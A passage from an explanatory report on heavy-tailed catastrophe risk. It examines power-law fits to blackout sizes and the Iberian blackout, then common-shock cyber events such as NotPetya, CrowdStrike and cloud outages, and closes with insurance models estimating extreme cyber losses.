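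Most of these exponents are at or below 1, so the average loss is finite only because a grid cannot lose more than its whole load. The exponent also determines how much of the total loss comes from large blackouts. If blackouts range from 25 to 25,000 MW, those above 2,500 MW account for 57% of all the power lost with an exponent of 0.7, a third with an exponent of 1, and 14% with an exponent of 1.3. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* concludes that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones. With the paper's exponent of 1, that is true only if costs rise faster than the power lost, which is plausible when large blackouts also last longer.

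### Testing the power law

To estimate the exponent, an analyst picks a smallest size L, keeps the n events above it, and computes

a = n / Σ ln(x/L)

where the sum runs over the sizes x of those events. Hartmann and colleagues try many values of L and keep the one at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data.

This produces an exponent even when the data do not follow a power law, so the fit needs a test. Analysts can generate artificial datasets from the fitted curve and count how many lie further from their own best fit than the real data lie from theirs. If very few do, the power law describes the data poorly. Analysts then fit other curves to the same events and compare how probable the data are under each curve.

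In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested whether the sizes of 211 US blackouts between 1984 and 2002, measured by customers affected, follow a power law. A power law with a tail exponent of 1.3 ± 0.3 fit well, but only for blackouts affecting more than about 230,000 customers. That left 59 events, too few to rule out a lognormal or even a thin-tailed exponential. Hines, Apt and Talukdar, in *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), found strong statistical support for a power law and no sign that large blackouts were becoming rarer. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found a power law plausible for the largest European failures but not for the whole dataset.

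These results make it likely that blackout sizes have a heavy tail, but its exact shape is uncertain, as in the storm record. The agreement between countries is better evidence than any single fit, though the studies measure size in different ways and several of them overlap.

### Two theories of the heavy tail

One explanation is self-organised criticality, which physicists illustrate with a sandpile. Grains falling one at a time steepen the pile until a single grain can set off a slide of any size. The slide flattens the slope and new grains steepen it again, so the pile stays near the point of collapse on its own. In a grid, growing demand pushes lines towards their limits, while blackouts prompt companies to strengthen the lines that failed. In a model by Carreras, Newman and Dobson, these two forces hold the grid close to its limits, and blackout sizes have a heavy tail.

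Carlson and Doyle proposed the other explanation, highly optimised tolerance, in which the heavy tail comes from good design. An engineer has a fixed budget and spends more of it on likely failures than on unlikely ones. Let p be the probability of a failure, and suppose that its size falls as 1/r when the engineer spends r on containing it. The engineer minimises the expected loss by spending in proportion to the square root of p. A failure 100 times less likely than another then gets a tenth of the protection and grows ten times as large. The system therefore copes well with the failures its designers expected but is vulnerable to others.

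Self-organised criticality and highly optimised tolerance can both reproduce the observed sizes of blackouts, so Hartmann and colleagues looked at timing. Self-organised criticality implies that events on a grid are correlated over long periods. The researchers found that failures of single generators, lines and transformers were mostly random in time, with some long-range correlation. The durations of the outages fitted highly optimised tolerance better, perhaps because companies station repair crews where faults are common. The data excluded blackouts, so the results are only indirect evidence about them.

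*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* offers a simpler explanation, that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. It estimates the exponent for US city sizes at 1.37, close to its estimate of 1.31 for blackouts. This would explain the number of customers affected, but not why a failure in one city spreads to the next.

The Iberian blackout fits highly optimised tolerance better than the sandpile model. Lightly loaded lines caused it, whereas in the sandpile model growing demand overloads the lines. Engineers had also prepared mainly for voltage that was too low, and in this blackout it was too high. Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez (2026), in *The overvoltage-driven blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on 28th April 2025*, observe that the scientific literature deals widely with collapses from low voltage. But one blackout cannot show which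 theory is right, and poor design would have left the same gap in preparation.

### Can fewer small blackouts mean more large ones?

Preventing small blackouts may make large ones more likely if blackouts are what prompts companies to strengthen a grid. In a 2003 paper on blackout mitigation, Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson tested this in their model. Some measures reduced blackouts of every size, but others reduced small blackouts and made large ones more frequent. Without small blackouts to prompt upgrades, demand can grow until many lines are close to their limits at the same time, and a failure can then spread further.

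The finding comes from a simplified model, and nobody has tested it on a real grid. Its strength depends on how much companies wait for failures before they invest. Hines and colleagues found that large North American blackouts did not become rarer, which is consistent with the finding but could have other explanations. The Iberian operators faced a faster version of the same trade-off when their measures against the oscillations used up the safety margin against high voltage.

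### Dragon kings

Power laws imply that large events are small events that happened to keep growing. But in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), the physicist Didier Sornette argues that some of the very largest events, which he calls dragon kings, are bigger than the power law for the rest would predict. He attributes their size to an extra mechanism, such as positive feedback, and thinks this mechanism often gives some warning.

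The claim about size is hard to test with blackouts. In a power law with tail exponent a, the chance that the largest event is more than r times as large as the second largest is r^(−a). With an exponent of 1, the largest is more than ten times the second largest in one record out of ten, and it would have to be more than 20 times as large to fall below the conventional 5% significance level. That is impossible on a grid that has lost a twentieth or more of its load in another blackout, because no blackout can exceed the whole load. Testing several of the largest events together is more powerful, but few grids have collapsed completely more than once or twice.

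The evidence for a separate mechanism is better. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts of generation, and within six seconds it lost all 25.6 gigawatts of load. Once the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe, the losses could not stop short of the whole system. But the same feedback between voltage and disconnections had driven the earlier, smaller losses, so the mechanism was not entirely separate.

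Whether such events are predictable depends on what is being predicted. In a model of network failures by Lin and colleagues (2018), the size of the first cluster of failures predicts well whether the whole network will collapse. For Iberia, Albustami and Taha simulated a 2,000-node grid in a similar state to find which of 74 possible disturbances could start a cascade. Their method flagged the drop in renewable output that did start one, along with 45 others. It would have shown operators that the grid was in a dangerous state, but not which disturbance would come. It also needs accurate data from inside the plants, because with measurements from the main grid alone it could not reach a safety conclusion for 98% of them.

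### What small failures can show about large ones

Small blackouts are common enough to give a reasonable estimate of the exponent, but extrapolating from them to large ones magnifies any error. Suppose a grid has ten blackouts a year of at least 100 MW. A power law with an exponent of 1.1 then gives one of at least 25,000 MW every 43 years. An exponent of 1.0 gives one every 25 years, and 0.7 gives one every five. All three exponents are published values for power lost. The calculation also assumes that the same power law holds for the largest blackouts, which it would not if a separate mechanism produced them.

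Small failures are more useful than large ones for finding weaknesses. A plant that disconnects at too low a voltage will probably do so first on an ordinary day, when the grid can absorb the loss. For this reason, the panel recommended that operators check every unexpected disconnection. It also noted that the causes in Iberia closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that ENTSO-E had found that high voltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia too.

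The checks can find only what operators record, and nobody was monitoring most of the rooftop panels that switched off in the first minute. Europe's official incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only if it stays above a threshold for more than 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) reproduces a section of the panel's report stating that Spain's voltage was above that threshold for 16 seconds. The surge that blacked out Spain and Portugal therefore did not count as a voltage violation, and a similar surge that died away harmlessly would not have either.

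## NotPetya and CrowdStrike: how one fault reaches thousands of organisations

Spain's power plants failed together because they shared a grid. Companies with no physical link can also fail together if they depend on the same software or the same data centres. In 2017 an attacker used a Ukrainian accounting program to reach companies around the world, and in 2024 a security firm accidentally crashed millions of computers.

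### NotPetya, June 2017

On 27 June 2017, malware later named NotPetya spread through Ukraine from an update to M.E.Doc, a program that businesses there used to file their taxes. The next day, *Companies, governments assess damage from latest malware (Update)* (Satter and Bajak, 2017) listed government offices, banks, cash machines, energy companies and supermarkets among the malware's victims. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine needed the program too, and the malware spread from those offices into their worldwide networks.

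NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. But its makers had not designed it to keep track of the keys that unlock them, so paying could not bring the files back. It spread between computers partly by using a tool that hackers had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had already published a fix for the flaw that the tool exploited, but one unpatched computer could expose the patched ones around it.

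Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020) announced charges against six officers of Russia's military intelligence service.

The Danish shipping company Maersk shut down systems at three of its businesses to contain NotPetya, and its recovery lasted until 9 July, according to iTnews' *Maersk's NotPetya losses could hit $378 million* (2017). Staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. They did most of the work by hand in the meantime, and volume fell by only about 20%. Maersk's 49,000 machines suggest that the malware reached more computers than the "tens of thousands" in more than 65 countries that SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Attack Costs Big Companies Millions* reports for the whole outbreak.

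### What NotPetya cost

The most reliable cost figures come from eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia, mostly from their filings to regulators. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, collected them. The last column shows each cost as a share of the company's total assets.

| Company | Reported cost | What happened | Cost as share of assets |
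|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines | 0.7% |
| FedEx | $400 million | Its subsidiary TNT Express still used manual processes six weeks later | 1.2% |
| Maersk | $300 million | Reinstalled its computer systems | 0.4% |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Disrupted logistics; $84 million went on forensic work and restoring networks | 0.3% |
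| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at some sites | 0.5% |
| Nuance | $92 million | Hospitals lost its transcription service | 1.6% |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Sites lost email for days | 0.6% |
| WPP | $15 million | Limited damage, because its systems were not fully integrated | 0.04% |

These costs add up to about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues used a database of almost a million trading relationships to find the companies' customers, and estimated that those customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The customers' own customers showed no significant losses.

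The attack did not significantly affect the eight companies' suppliers either, but a longer stoppage can harm suppliers. When ransomware halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, it affected more than 5,000 organisations in its supply and distribution chain and cost as much as £2.1 billion, according to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

The usual figure for the total damage from NotPetya is $10 billion. Mike Christman, an FBI official, gave it in 2020 along with a count of 300 victims, as Ward reported for the Pennsylvania news outlet TribLive. It is unclear whether the $10 billion includes losses to customers. If it does, it would leave little for Ukraine, where most of the victims were, because the eight companies and their customers account for $9.1 billion.

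The Ukrainian share is just as uncertain. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET as saying that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, while *NotPetya (2017)*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, says that 80% of the affected systems were there. The second version is more plausible. If 80% of a $10 billion loss had been in Ukraine, $2 billion would be left for everyone else, and the eight companies would account for nearly all of it.

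Financial losses are also a poor measure of some of the harm. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group, spent about $2 million on repairs, but it lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a faulty update, and the computers that installed it crashed and could not restart properly. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. They included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was greater than that small share suggests.

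CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but that did not help computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, and recovery took days. There was no attack, and most of the data survived. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines before it reached the rest.

The insurance firm Parametrix estimated within a week that the CrowdStrike outage would cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, $5.4 billion. It expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of that, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. Spread over the 8.5 million affected machines, the total loss is about $640 each, which is too low because the estimate leaves out smaller and foreign companies. Maersk lost about $6,000 to NotPetya in 2017 for each machine it reinstalled. NotPetya therefore probably did much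 more damage per computer, though CrowdStrike's update reached many more of them.

### Cloud outages

Many companies now rent computing and storage from cloud providers instead of running their own machines. In October 2025 a system error at the largest provider, Amazon Web Services, affected more than 1,000 companies and millions of internet users. Nine days later a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud. In November an error at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made many of them unreachable for several hours.

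Allianz Commercial describes the CrowdStrike and AWS failures as near misses. In its survey of more than 3,000 risk specialists, 47% picked a global internet outage as a plausible black swan for the next five years. Such an outage is a grey swan by the definitions used here, since so many specialists already consider it possible.

### Why a record hides a common shock

Engineers and insurers use the term "common shock" for a single cause that makes many otherwise separate systems fail together. Past records can be a very poor measure of such shocks.

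If 1,000 firms each have a 0.5% chance per year of a serious computer failure of their own, there are five failures in a typical year. If they also share a supplier that has a 1% chance each year of failing and stopping half of them, the yearly average rises by 500 × 0.01 = 5 failures, to 10.

About 99 years in 100 have around five failures, and the other has around 500, so hardly any year has 10. The table shows what a 20-year record would contain.

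| Supplier failures in 20 years | Chance | Average number of firms failing per year in the record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 5 |
| One | 16.5% | 30 |
| Two or more | 1.7% | 55 or more |

The most likely record therefore shows half the true average, and the next most likely shows three times as much. A 20-year record is unlikely to give a figure close to 10, however carefully the firms report.

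An insurer needs to know how failures cluster as well as how often they happen. Each firm has about a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, an insurer of all 1,000 firms would expect 10 claims a year, and fewer than one year in 500 would bring more than 20. With the shared supplier, it receives about 500 claims once a century. If one firm fails, the chance that a given other firm fails in the same year rises from 1% to about 25%, because the supplier causes half of all failures and takes down half of the firms when it fails. Insuring ten times as many firms does not help if they use the same supplier, because the bad year then brings 5,000 claims.

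### Cyberattacks as epidemics

With so few common shocks on record, researchers have to model them. Some borrow from epidemiology, where the standard SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed members. If S, I and R are their shares, then

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which infected members infect others and γ is the rate at which they recover. At the start, when almost everyone is susceptible, each infected member infects β/γ others on average. An outbreak grows if that number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

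*A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026) adapts the SIR epidemic model to companies. It treats each firm as a group of one to twelve units, such as subsidiaries. Malware enters a unit from outside the firm and may then spread to its sister units. The rates vary randomly over time, so the model produces many possible outbreaks instead of one.

The model was fitted to the daily number of victims of LockBit, a ransomware group, from May to July 2024. In the fitted model, infection spreads from one unit to a sister unit with a probability of 59%. Because β is 0.547 and γ is 0.678, each infected unit infects only about 0.8 units in other firms, so the outbreak would die out without spread inside firms. When internal spread is included, each infected unit leads to about 1.4 more, by the paper's formula and its distribution of firm sizes. The same formula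 gives less than one new infection if the chance of internal spread falls below about 18%. WPP's small loss in 2017 is consistent with this, since the company had not fully integrated its systems.

The average simulated outbreak peaked on day 38, as the real one did, with 317 infected units against 273 in the data. The researchers then applied the model to firms in the Paris region. They had data on 2,929 firms and calculated insurance claims for the 621 with more than one unit. Over a 100-day outbreak, the median claim was about €51 million, or 1.3 days of the firms' combined revenue, and the chance of claims above €55 million was about 6%.

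That range is too narrow to describe the risk from cyberattacks in general. All the simulated outbreaks use rates fitted to the same three months of LockBit's activity, so at best they describe another outbreak like that one. The researchers also assumed that an infected unit loses 83% of its revenue on average. To calculate the chance of losses from several outbreaks, they assumed that one begins about every two and a half years.

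Matching the date of the peak is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers had fitted it to the same victims and many models that rise and fall once could match a single curve. The data did not include the victims' sizes or how many subsidiaries they had, so Hillairet and colleagues estimated size from the mix of industries attacked and subsidiaries from each firm's revenue. The 59% chance of internal spread therefore depends on guesses about how many units each firm has and which firms LockBit attacked.

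It is also doubtful that LockBit's victims infected one another. Ransomware gangs largely break into organisations one at a time, so a rise and fall in the number of victims may reflect how busy the gangs were. The victim counts come from public sources, including the gangs' own websites, and may miss firms that pay quietly. NotPetya spread by itself inside networks, but its first victims got it by installing the same update, not from one another.

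### A stress test for cloud failure

Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, model an insurer whose customers may share a cloud provider. In ordinary times, outages hit customers separately and the insurer can spread the cost among them. In the stressed case, one provider fails and all its users lose service for the same length of time.

The loss to each customer depends on how long the outage lasts (T), how soon a backup plan starts (U), and how long the customer takes to return to normal afterwards (V). If a day without service costs a, and the backup cuts this to a fraction b, a customer whose backup starts in time loses

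a × [U + b(T − U) + bV/2]

The last term assumes that losses fall steadily to zero during the recovery. If an outage lasts five days, the backup starts after two days and cuts the daily loss to 40%, and the recovery takes two days, the customer loses the equivalent of 2 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 3.6 full days, compared with six without a backup. At €2,700 per full day, that is about €9,700 instead of €16,200.

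Lopez and Nkameni applied this to 5,000 invented small and medium-sized firms and five invented providers. An average outage lasted two days, and one firm in five had no working backup plan. They tried three shapes of the Weibull distribution for outage lengths, the same family Moriña and colleagues used for the gaps between solar storms. The middle column gives the chance, for each shape, that an outage lasts longer than ten days.

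| Shape of the distribution | Outage longer than 10 days | Average loss per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (heaviest tail) | 4.2%, or 1 in 24 | €5,770 |
| 1 (exponential) | 0.7%, or 1 in 150 | €5,860 |
| 1.5 (lightest tail) | 0.007%, or 1 in 15,000 | €6,180 |

The curve with the heaviest tail has the lowest average loss because it includes many very short outages that cost little, and backup plans reduce the losses from long ones. An insurer that looked only at average claims would see almost no difference between the three curves, although the chance of a ten-day outage differs by a factor of about 600.

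The researchers then calculated how an insurer should divide its business among customers of the five providers to keep ordinary losses steady and limit the loss if any provider failed completely, while still earning a target profit. In most versions, the largest share went to the provider most likely to fail, with an 81% chance each year. Premiums rise with expected losses, so customers of an unreliable provider bring in more money. Giving more weight to the possibility of complete failure reduced this concentration. An insurer that judged its business only by ordinary years could therefore take on enough exposure to be ruined in a bad year.

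The stress test gives no probability for a complete failure. It also assumes that no single claim is enormous. This is reasonable when policies cap what the insurer pays, but it means the results are not estimates of the damage to the economy.

### Why neither model can be calibrated well

Both models need data on past events, and there is little of it. Lopez and Nkameni name only two worldwide cyberattacks that hit very many organisations at once, NotPetya and WannaCry, both in 2017. Public data on cloud outages are scarce and incomplete, and the technology changes so fast that old outages may be a poor guide to new ones. Lopez and Nkameni describe their failure rates, outage lengths and daily losses as scenario assumptions, partly based on a 2018 report from Lloyd's. The estimates of total losses in the next section have the same problem.

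In the example of the 1,000 firms, an insurer cannot establish from a 20-year record that the supplier has a 1% chance of failing each year, but it can find out that half of the firms use that supplier by asking them. The stress test is therefore more useful than the epidemic model for an insurer deciding how much business to accept, because the stress test's main input is a list of who depends on whom.

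A company's list of the suppliers it depends on will have gaps. If asked in 2016, Maersk's headquarters would probably have named large software suppliers and left out a tax program in a Ukrainian office. Many firms also do not know what their suppliers depend on.

### Are a few large providers safer?

Five companies held more than 95% of the cloud market in 2022, according to a survey that Lopez and Nkameni cite. Michael Bruch of Allianz calls this concentration "a new kind of 'monopoly risk'". But large providers can afford specialists and spare equipment that a small firm cannot, and a firm that leaves them may have more outages.

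Suppose 1,000 firms run their own computers and each has a 5% chance per year of a serious outage. About 50 fail every year. If they all move to one provider with a 1% chance per year of failing completely, the average falls to 10 a year, but all 1,000 fail together when the provider does. If the total cost is proportional to the number of firms that stop, the move cuts the average annual cost by 80%.

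Costs may grow faster than that, because customers of a stopped firm cannot turn to rivals that have stopped too. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers with fewer alternatives lost more in 2017. If the total cost grows with the square of the number of stopped firms, the shared provider is about four times as costly as separate computers. To break even, it would have to fail only once in about 390 years, making it 20 times as reliable as each firm. Similarly, in the model of a 2022 study for the EU's securities regulator, cited by Lopez and Nkameni, outsourcing makes the financial system safer only if cloud providers are significantly more resilient than the firms they serve.

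Nobody can check from experience whether a provider is that reliable. Cloud computing in its present form is about 20 years old, and even 20 years without a complete failure would be compatible with a failure chance of up to 14% a year, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The square is only an illustration, since no one has measured how the cost grows when thousands of firms stop together.

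The example overstates the risk from large providers, because they divide their data centres into regions and a fault often stays within one of them, as the AWS failure of October 2025 largely did. Lopez and Nkameni assume that all of a provider's users fail together, but call this assumption very conservative. For a single firm, a large provider is probably the safer choice. A regulator has more reason to worry about concentration, because it has to consider hospitals, banks and shops all stopping at once.

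Using several providers helps only if they do not share a weakness. CrowdStrike's update crashed Windows machines whether their owners ran them in an office or rented them from a cloud company. When a data centre of the French provider OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers who had paid for backups still lost their data because the backups were in the same building.

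## What could the worst cyber event cost?

The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost is $10 billion. Estimates of what a future event could cost range from under $1 billion to $3.5 trillion. Some researchers extrapolate from past losses, and others imagine a disaster and calculate its cost.

### Twenty-four past catastrophes

The fullest record of past losses is *Rewriting History* (2026) by Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent. It lists 24 catastrophic cyber events from 1998 to 2024 and gives the cost of each in 2025 dollars. To qualify, an event had to cost at least $800 million and affect a significant number of victims. A $1 billion threshold would have removed two events from an already short list.

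| Period | Events | Total loss | Average per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | $293 billion | $21 billion |
| 2005–2019 | 6 | $58 billion | $10 billion |
| 2020–2024 | 4 | $5 billion | $1.3 billion |

The first seven years account for 82% of the losses. Two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, cost about $73 billion each and together make up 41% of the total. Johansmeyer thinks that security has improved as the internet has matured and that fears of a ruinous attack are exaggerated. The 24 events cost $356 billion in total, not much more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone.

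The figures for the early events are weak. Johansmeyer found 93 estimates in 20 sources, many of them popular lists of the worst computer viruses, which often repeat one another. For eight events the only source is mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. Johansmeyer acknowledges this, calling the figure for one 1998 virus "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

The list's choices between conflicting estimates also make the decline in losses look steeper. Published figures for MyDoom run from $4 billion to $38.5 billion, and the list uses $38 billion. For the 2023 attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit, the range is $1 billion to $15.8 billion, and the list uses $1 billion. Each choice has a reason. Most sources for MyDoom give the high figure, and insurance executives said privately that $1 billion was more realistic for MOVEit, according to The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes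 show an intensifying trend*. But taking the lowest published figure for every event up to 2004 and the highest for every later one cuts the early years' share of losses from 82% to about 54%. Losses were probably concentrated in the early years, but nobody knows how far they have fallen since.

Applying the formula that analysts use for blackout sizes to these 24 losses gives a tail exponent of about 0.5 (95% range roughly 0.3 to 0.7), which means a very heavy tail. But with a tail that heavy, there would be only about a 7% chance that none of the 24 events exceeded $73 billion, so the probability of very large losses may fall faster than a power law predicts.

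### Learning from smaller events

Twenty-four events are too few to test a curve properly, so Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied smaller ones in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. Their "cyber kittens" are events that hit at least two organisations and cost less than $1 billion. They assume that kittens and catastrophes follow the same distribution, so they can use the common small events to estimate how rare the large ones are.

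The researchers started with insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to classify each claim, based on its description, as an isolated loss or part of a wider event, and to name the event. This produced more than 150 events linked to over 5,000 claims. The researchers checked 600 of the labels by hand and found four mistakes.

They did not measure size by insurance payouts, because payouts leave out the part of a loss below the deductible and the part above the policy limit. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes a comparison of 26 documented incidents with almost 70,000 claims, in which the full losses reached up to 140 times the benchmark for the highest claims. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because Cyberwrite, the company behind it, sells loss estimates to insurers, and documented incidents are usually the worst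 ones. Even so, payouts clearly understate some large losses.

Henderson and colleagues instead counted the organisations that filed a claim for each event, giving each claim more weight in years with fewer claims. Four events from Johansmeyer's list fall in the period: MOVEit, CrowdStrike, and the attacks on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, and CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. All four ranked in the top ten, with MOVEit first.

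The number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, in *Behind the Firewall* (2025), counts about 2,620 organisations hit through MOVEit and 63,000 through Change Healthcare. Dividing Johansmeyer's cost totals by these counts gives about $380,000 per organisation for MOVEit and $25,000 for Change Healthcare.

### The power-law test

Henderson and colleagues used the same test that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman applied to blackouts. About 52% of the datasets simulated from the fitted curve matched a power law less closely than the real data did. Analysts reject a power law when the share is below 10%, so this result does not rule one out.

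The fitted tail exponent is 0.74, so an event ten times as large is 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times rarer. The paper reports 1.74, which is the exponent of the probability density. One of its equations uses 1.74 where it should use 0.74, but the 5.5 is correct.

The power law passed the test, but it may not be the right curve. Henderson and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times and compared three curves on each sample. On average, a lognormal curve and a power law with a cut-off, which makes very large events much rarer, both fitted slightly better than the pure power law, but the differences were too small to count as evidence for any of the three. The researchers kept the pure power law because they wanted an upper bound on the risk.

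Extending the curve gives the return periods below. The dollar figures assume that MOVEit cost $2 billion. The last column is a separate calculation that starts from 4.2 years and applies the single exponent of 0.74.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Loss | Average return period | Standard deviation | Return period with exponent 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
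| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years | 23 years |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years | 127 years |
| 250 | $500 billion | 474 years | 1,904 years | 250 years |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years | 697 years |

The paper's main result is an average return period of 206 years for an event 100 times as large as MOVEit. The standard deviation is three times that average, a sign that a few of the 10,000 samples gave extremely long return periods and pulled the average up. Averaging return periods makes the risk look smaller, as it did with solar storms, and 127 years is probably a better central figure. The 906 years in the bottom row also looks too short, because return periods averaged over several power laws should grow faster as events get larger, and here their growth slows.

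### How much was MOVEit?

All the dollar figures in the table scale with the cost of MOVEit. Guy Carpenter's preliminary estimate of the insured loss is $500 million, so Johansmeyer's total of $1 billion implies that insurance covered half of the damage. If it covered a fifth, MOVEit cost $2.5 billion and the event 100 times larger would cost $250 billion. If MOVEit cost $15.8 billion, the highest published estimate, the larger event would cost about $1.6 trillion.

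Past events offer a rough check. If MOVEit cost $2 billion, the paper's table implies a loss of at least $20 billion about every 28 years. Johansmeyer's list contains five such losses in 27 years. If the true average gap were 28 years, the chance of five or more would be about 0.3%. But all five came before 2005, so the curve fits recent history much better than the early years, as expected given that its data come from 2020 to 2024.

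The two studies are not independent, because Henderson and colleagues took their dollar values from Johansmeyer's list and thank Johansmeyer for guidance. They conclude that cyber risk is easier to insure than people tend to think, since five natural disasters in the last 20 years have each cost more than $100 billion. That comparison holds only if their curve is accurate for events far larger than any in their data.

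### An average that depends on the ceiling

Because a tail exponent of 0.74 is below 1, the average loss is infinite unless losses have a ceiling. If they do, the expected loss depends on where that ceiling is. Henderson and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

Each tenfold step up in size makes events 10 times as costly and 5.5 times as rare. It therefore adds 10/5.5, or about 1.8, times as much expected loss as the step before. More generally, for a high ceiling H and tail exponent a,

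expected loss ∝ H^(1−a)

so raising the ceiling tenfold multiplies the expected loss by about 10^0.26, which is again 1.8. The table works this out for events of at least $20 million, with a $2 billion event every 4.2 years. An event that would pass the ceiling costs exactly the ceiling.

| Ceiling on a single event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2.9 billion |
| $200 billion | $5.7 billion |
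| $2 trillion | $10.6 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19.7 billion |

The estimate changes almost sevenfold depending on the ceiling chosen, and five years of claims cannot show which ceiling is right. An insurer can set its own ceiling by limiting what each policy pays, but a government has to deal with the whole loss.

One reason to expect losses to level off below the theoretical maximum is that people react to a disaster while it is happening, as Henderson and colleagues point out. During NotPetya, companies that the malware had not yet reached switched off their computers. If such reactions limit the largest events, the true curve is closer to the power law with a cut-off, which fitted the claims about equally well.

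### Commercial catastrophe models

Insurers mostly use commercial catastrophe models, which simulate many possible events and estimate which companies each would hit, how badly, and what insurance would pay. Guy Carpenter applied the three models with the longest history to the 2024 global cyber insurance market, which had about $16.6 billion in premiums.

| Model | 50-year insured loss | 200-year insured loss | 200-year loss divided by 50-year loss |
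|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion | 1.8 |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion | 2.6 |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion | 3.0 |

A year earlier, the same exercise had put the 200-year loss at $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. The estimates rose, although no catastrophe had happened, because companies had bought more cover and the firms had updated their models.

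These figures are far below the $200 billion or more that Henderson and colleagues' curve gives at a similar return period, but they include only insured losses. Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of the CrowdStrike loss, and the same share of $200 billion would be $20 billion to $40 billion, close to the commercial range. Policy limits can also explain why the commercial curves rise more slowly than Henderson and colleagues' curve. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.74, the 200-year loss is 6.5 times the 50-year loss, compared with two or three times in the commercial models.

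The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence. Guy Carpenter writes that all three models "remain untested" on large catastrophes and depend heavily on expert judgement. They also did not properly account for accidental failures like CrowdStrike's.

Stephen Clark of Guidewire Cyence argues in the same study that each year without a major cyber event is also informative. In the table, a loss of about $24 billion to $25 billion is a 50-year event for CyberCube and a 200-year event for Cyence. The chance of ten years without such a loss is 82% under CyberCube's model and 95% under Cyence's, so a quiet decade favours Cyence by odds of only 1.16 to 1. It would take about 150 quiet years to reach odds of 10 to 1.

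### Why the models disagree

For *Under the Lens*, Guy Carpenter ran a sample of insurance policies through all three models and measured how far the estimates differed for each policy, to find out which kinds of company produced the largest differences. Annual revenue had the most effect, and the estimates differed most for firms with revenue below $5 million. Data on small firms are scarce, and each modelling company fills the gaps in its own way. Industry had the second-largest effect, partly because the models group industries differently.

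That study, from June 2023, found that the models were gradually converging. Nine months later, Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) repeated the exercise with new versions of the models and 50,000 policies, and their loss estimates were not necessarily converging. Guidewire Cyence had removed some of its most severe events to make its extreme losses plausible. CyberCube had raised its largest loss estimates because it now expected the worst events to hit more companies. For rare, very large events, a company's revenue mattered even more and its industry less, because such events hit companies of every kind.

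The two firms probably changed their models in opposite directions because there had been no disaster to check either model against. For *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role*, Johansmeyer (2024) interviewed five current and former employees of modelling companies, and the lack of past events and the shortage of data were among the main themes. The paper also quotes a US Treasury official who said that the reliability of cyber models "has a long way to go".

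### Imagined disasters

A scenario estimates the cost of a chosen event without estimating how often such events happen. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* uses one model to calculate six scenarios for the United States. The model starts with a drop in output in the industries that an attack hits, follows the shortages into the industries that depend on them, and lets each industry recover at its own speed. The last two rows of the table show much larger scenarios from Lloyd's.

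| Scenario | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| A large cloud provider fails | $0.54 to $1.26 billion |
| Attackers cripple internet backbone companies for a week | $1.5 billion |
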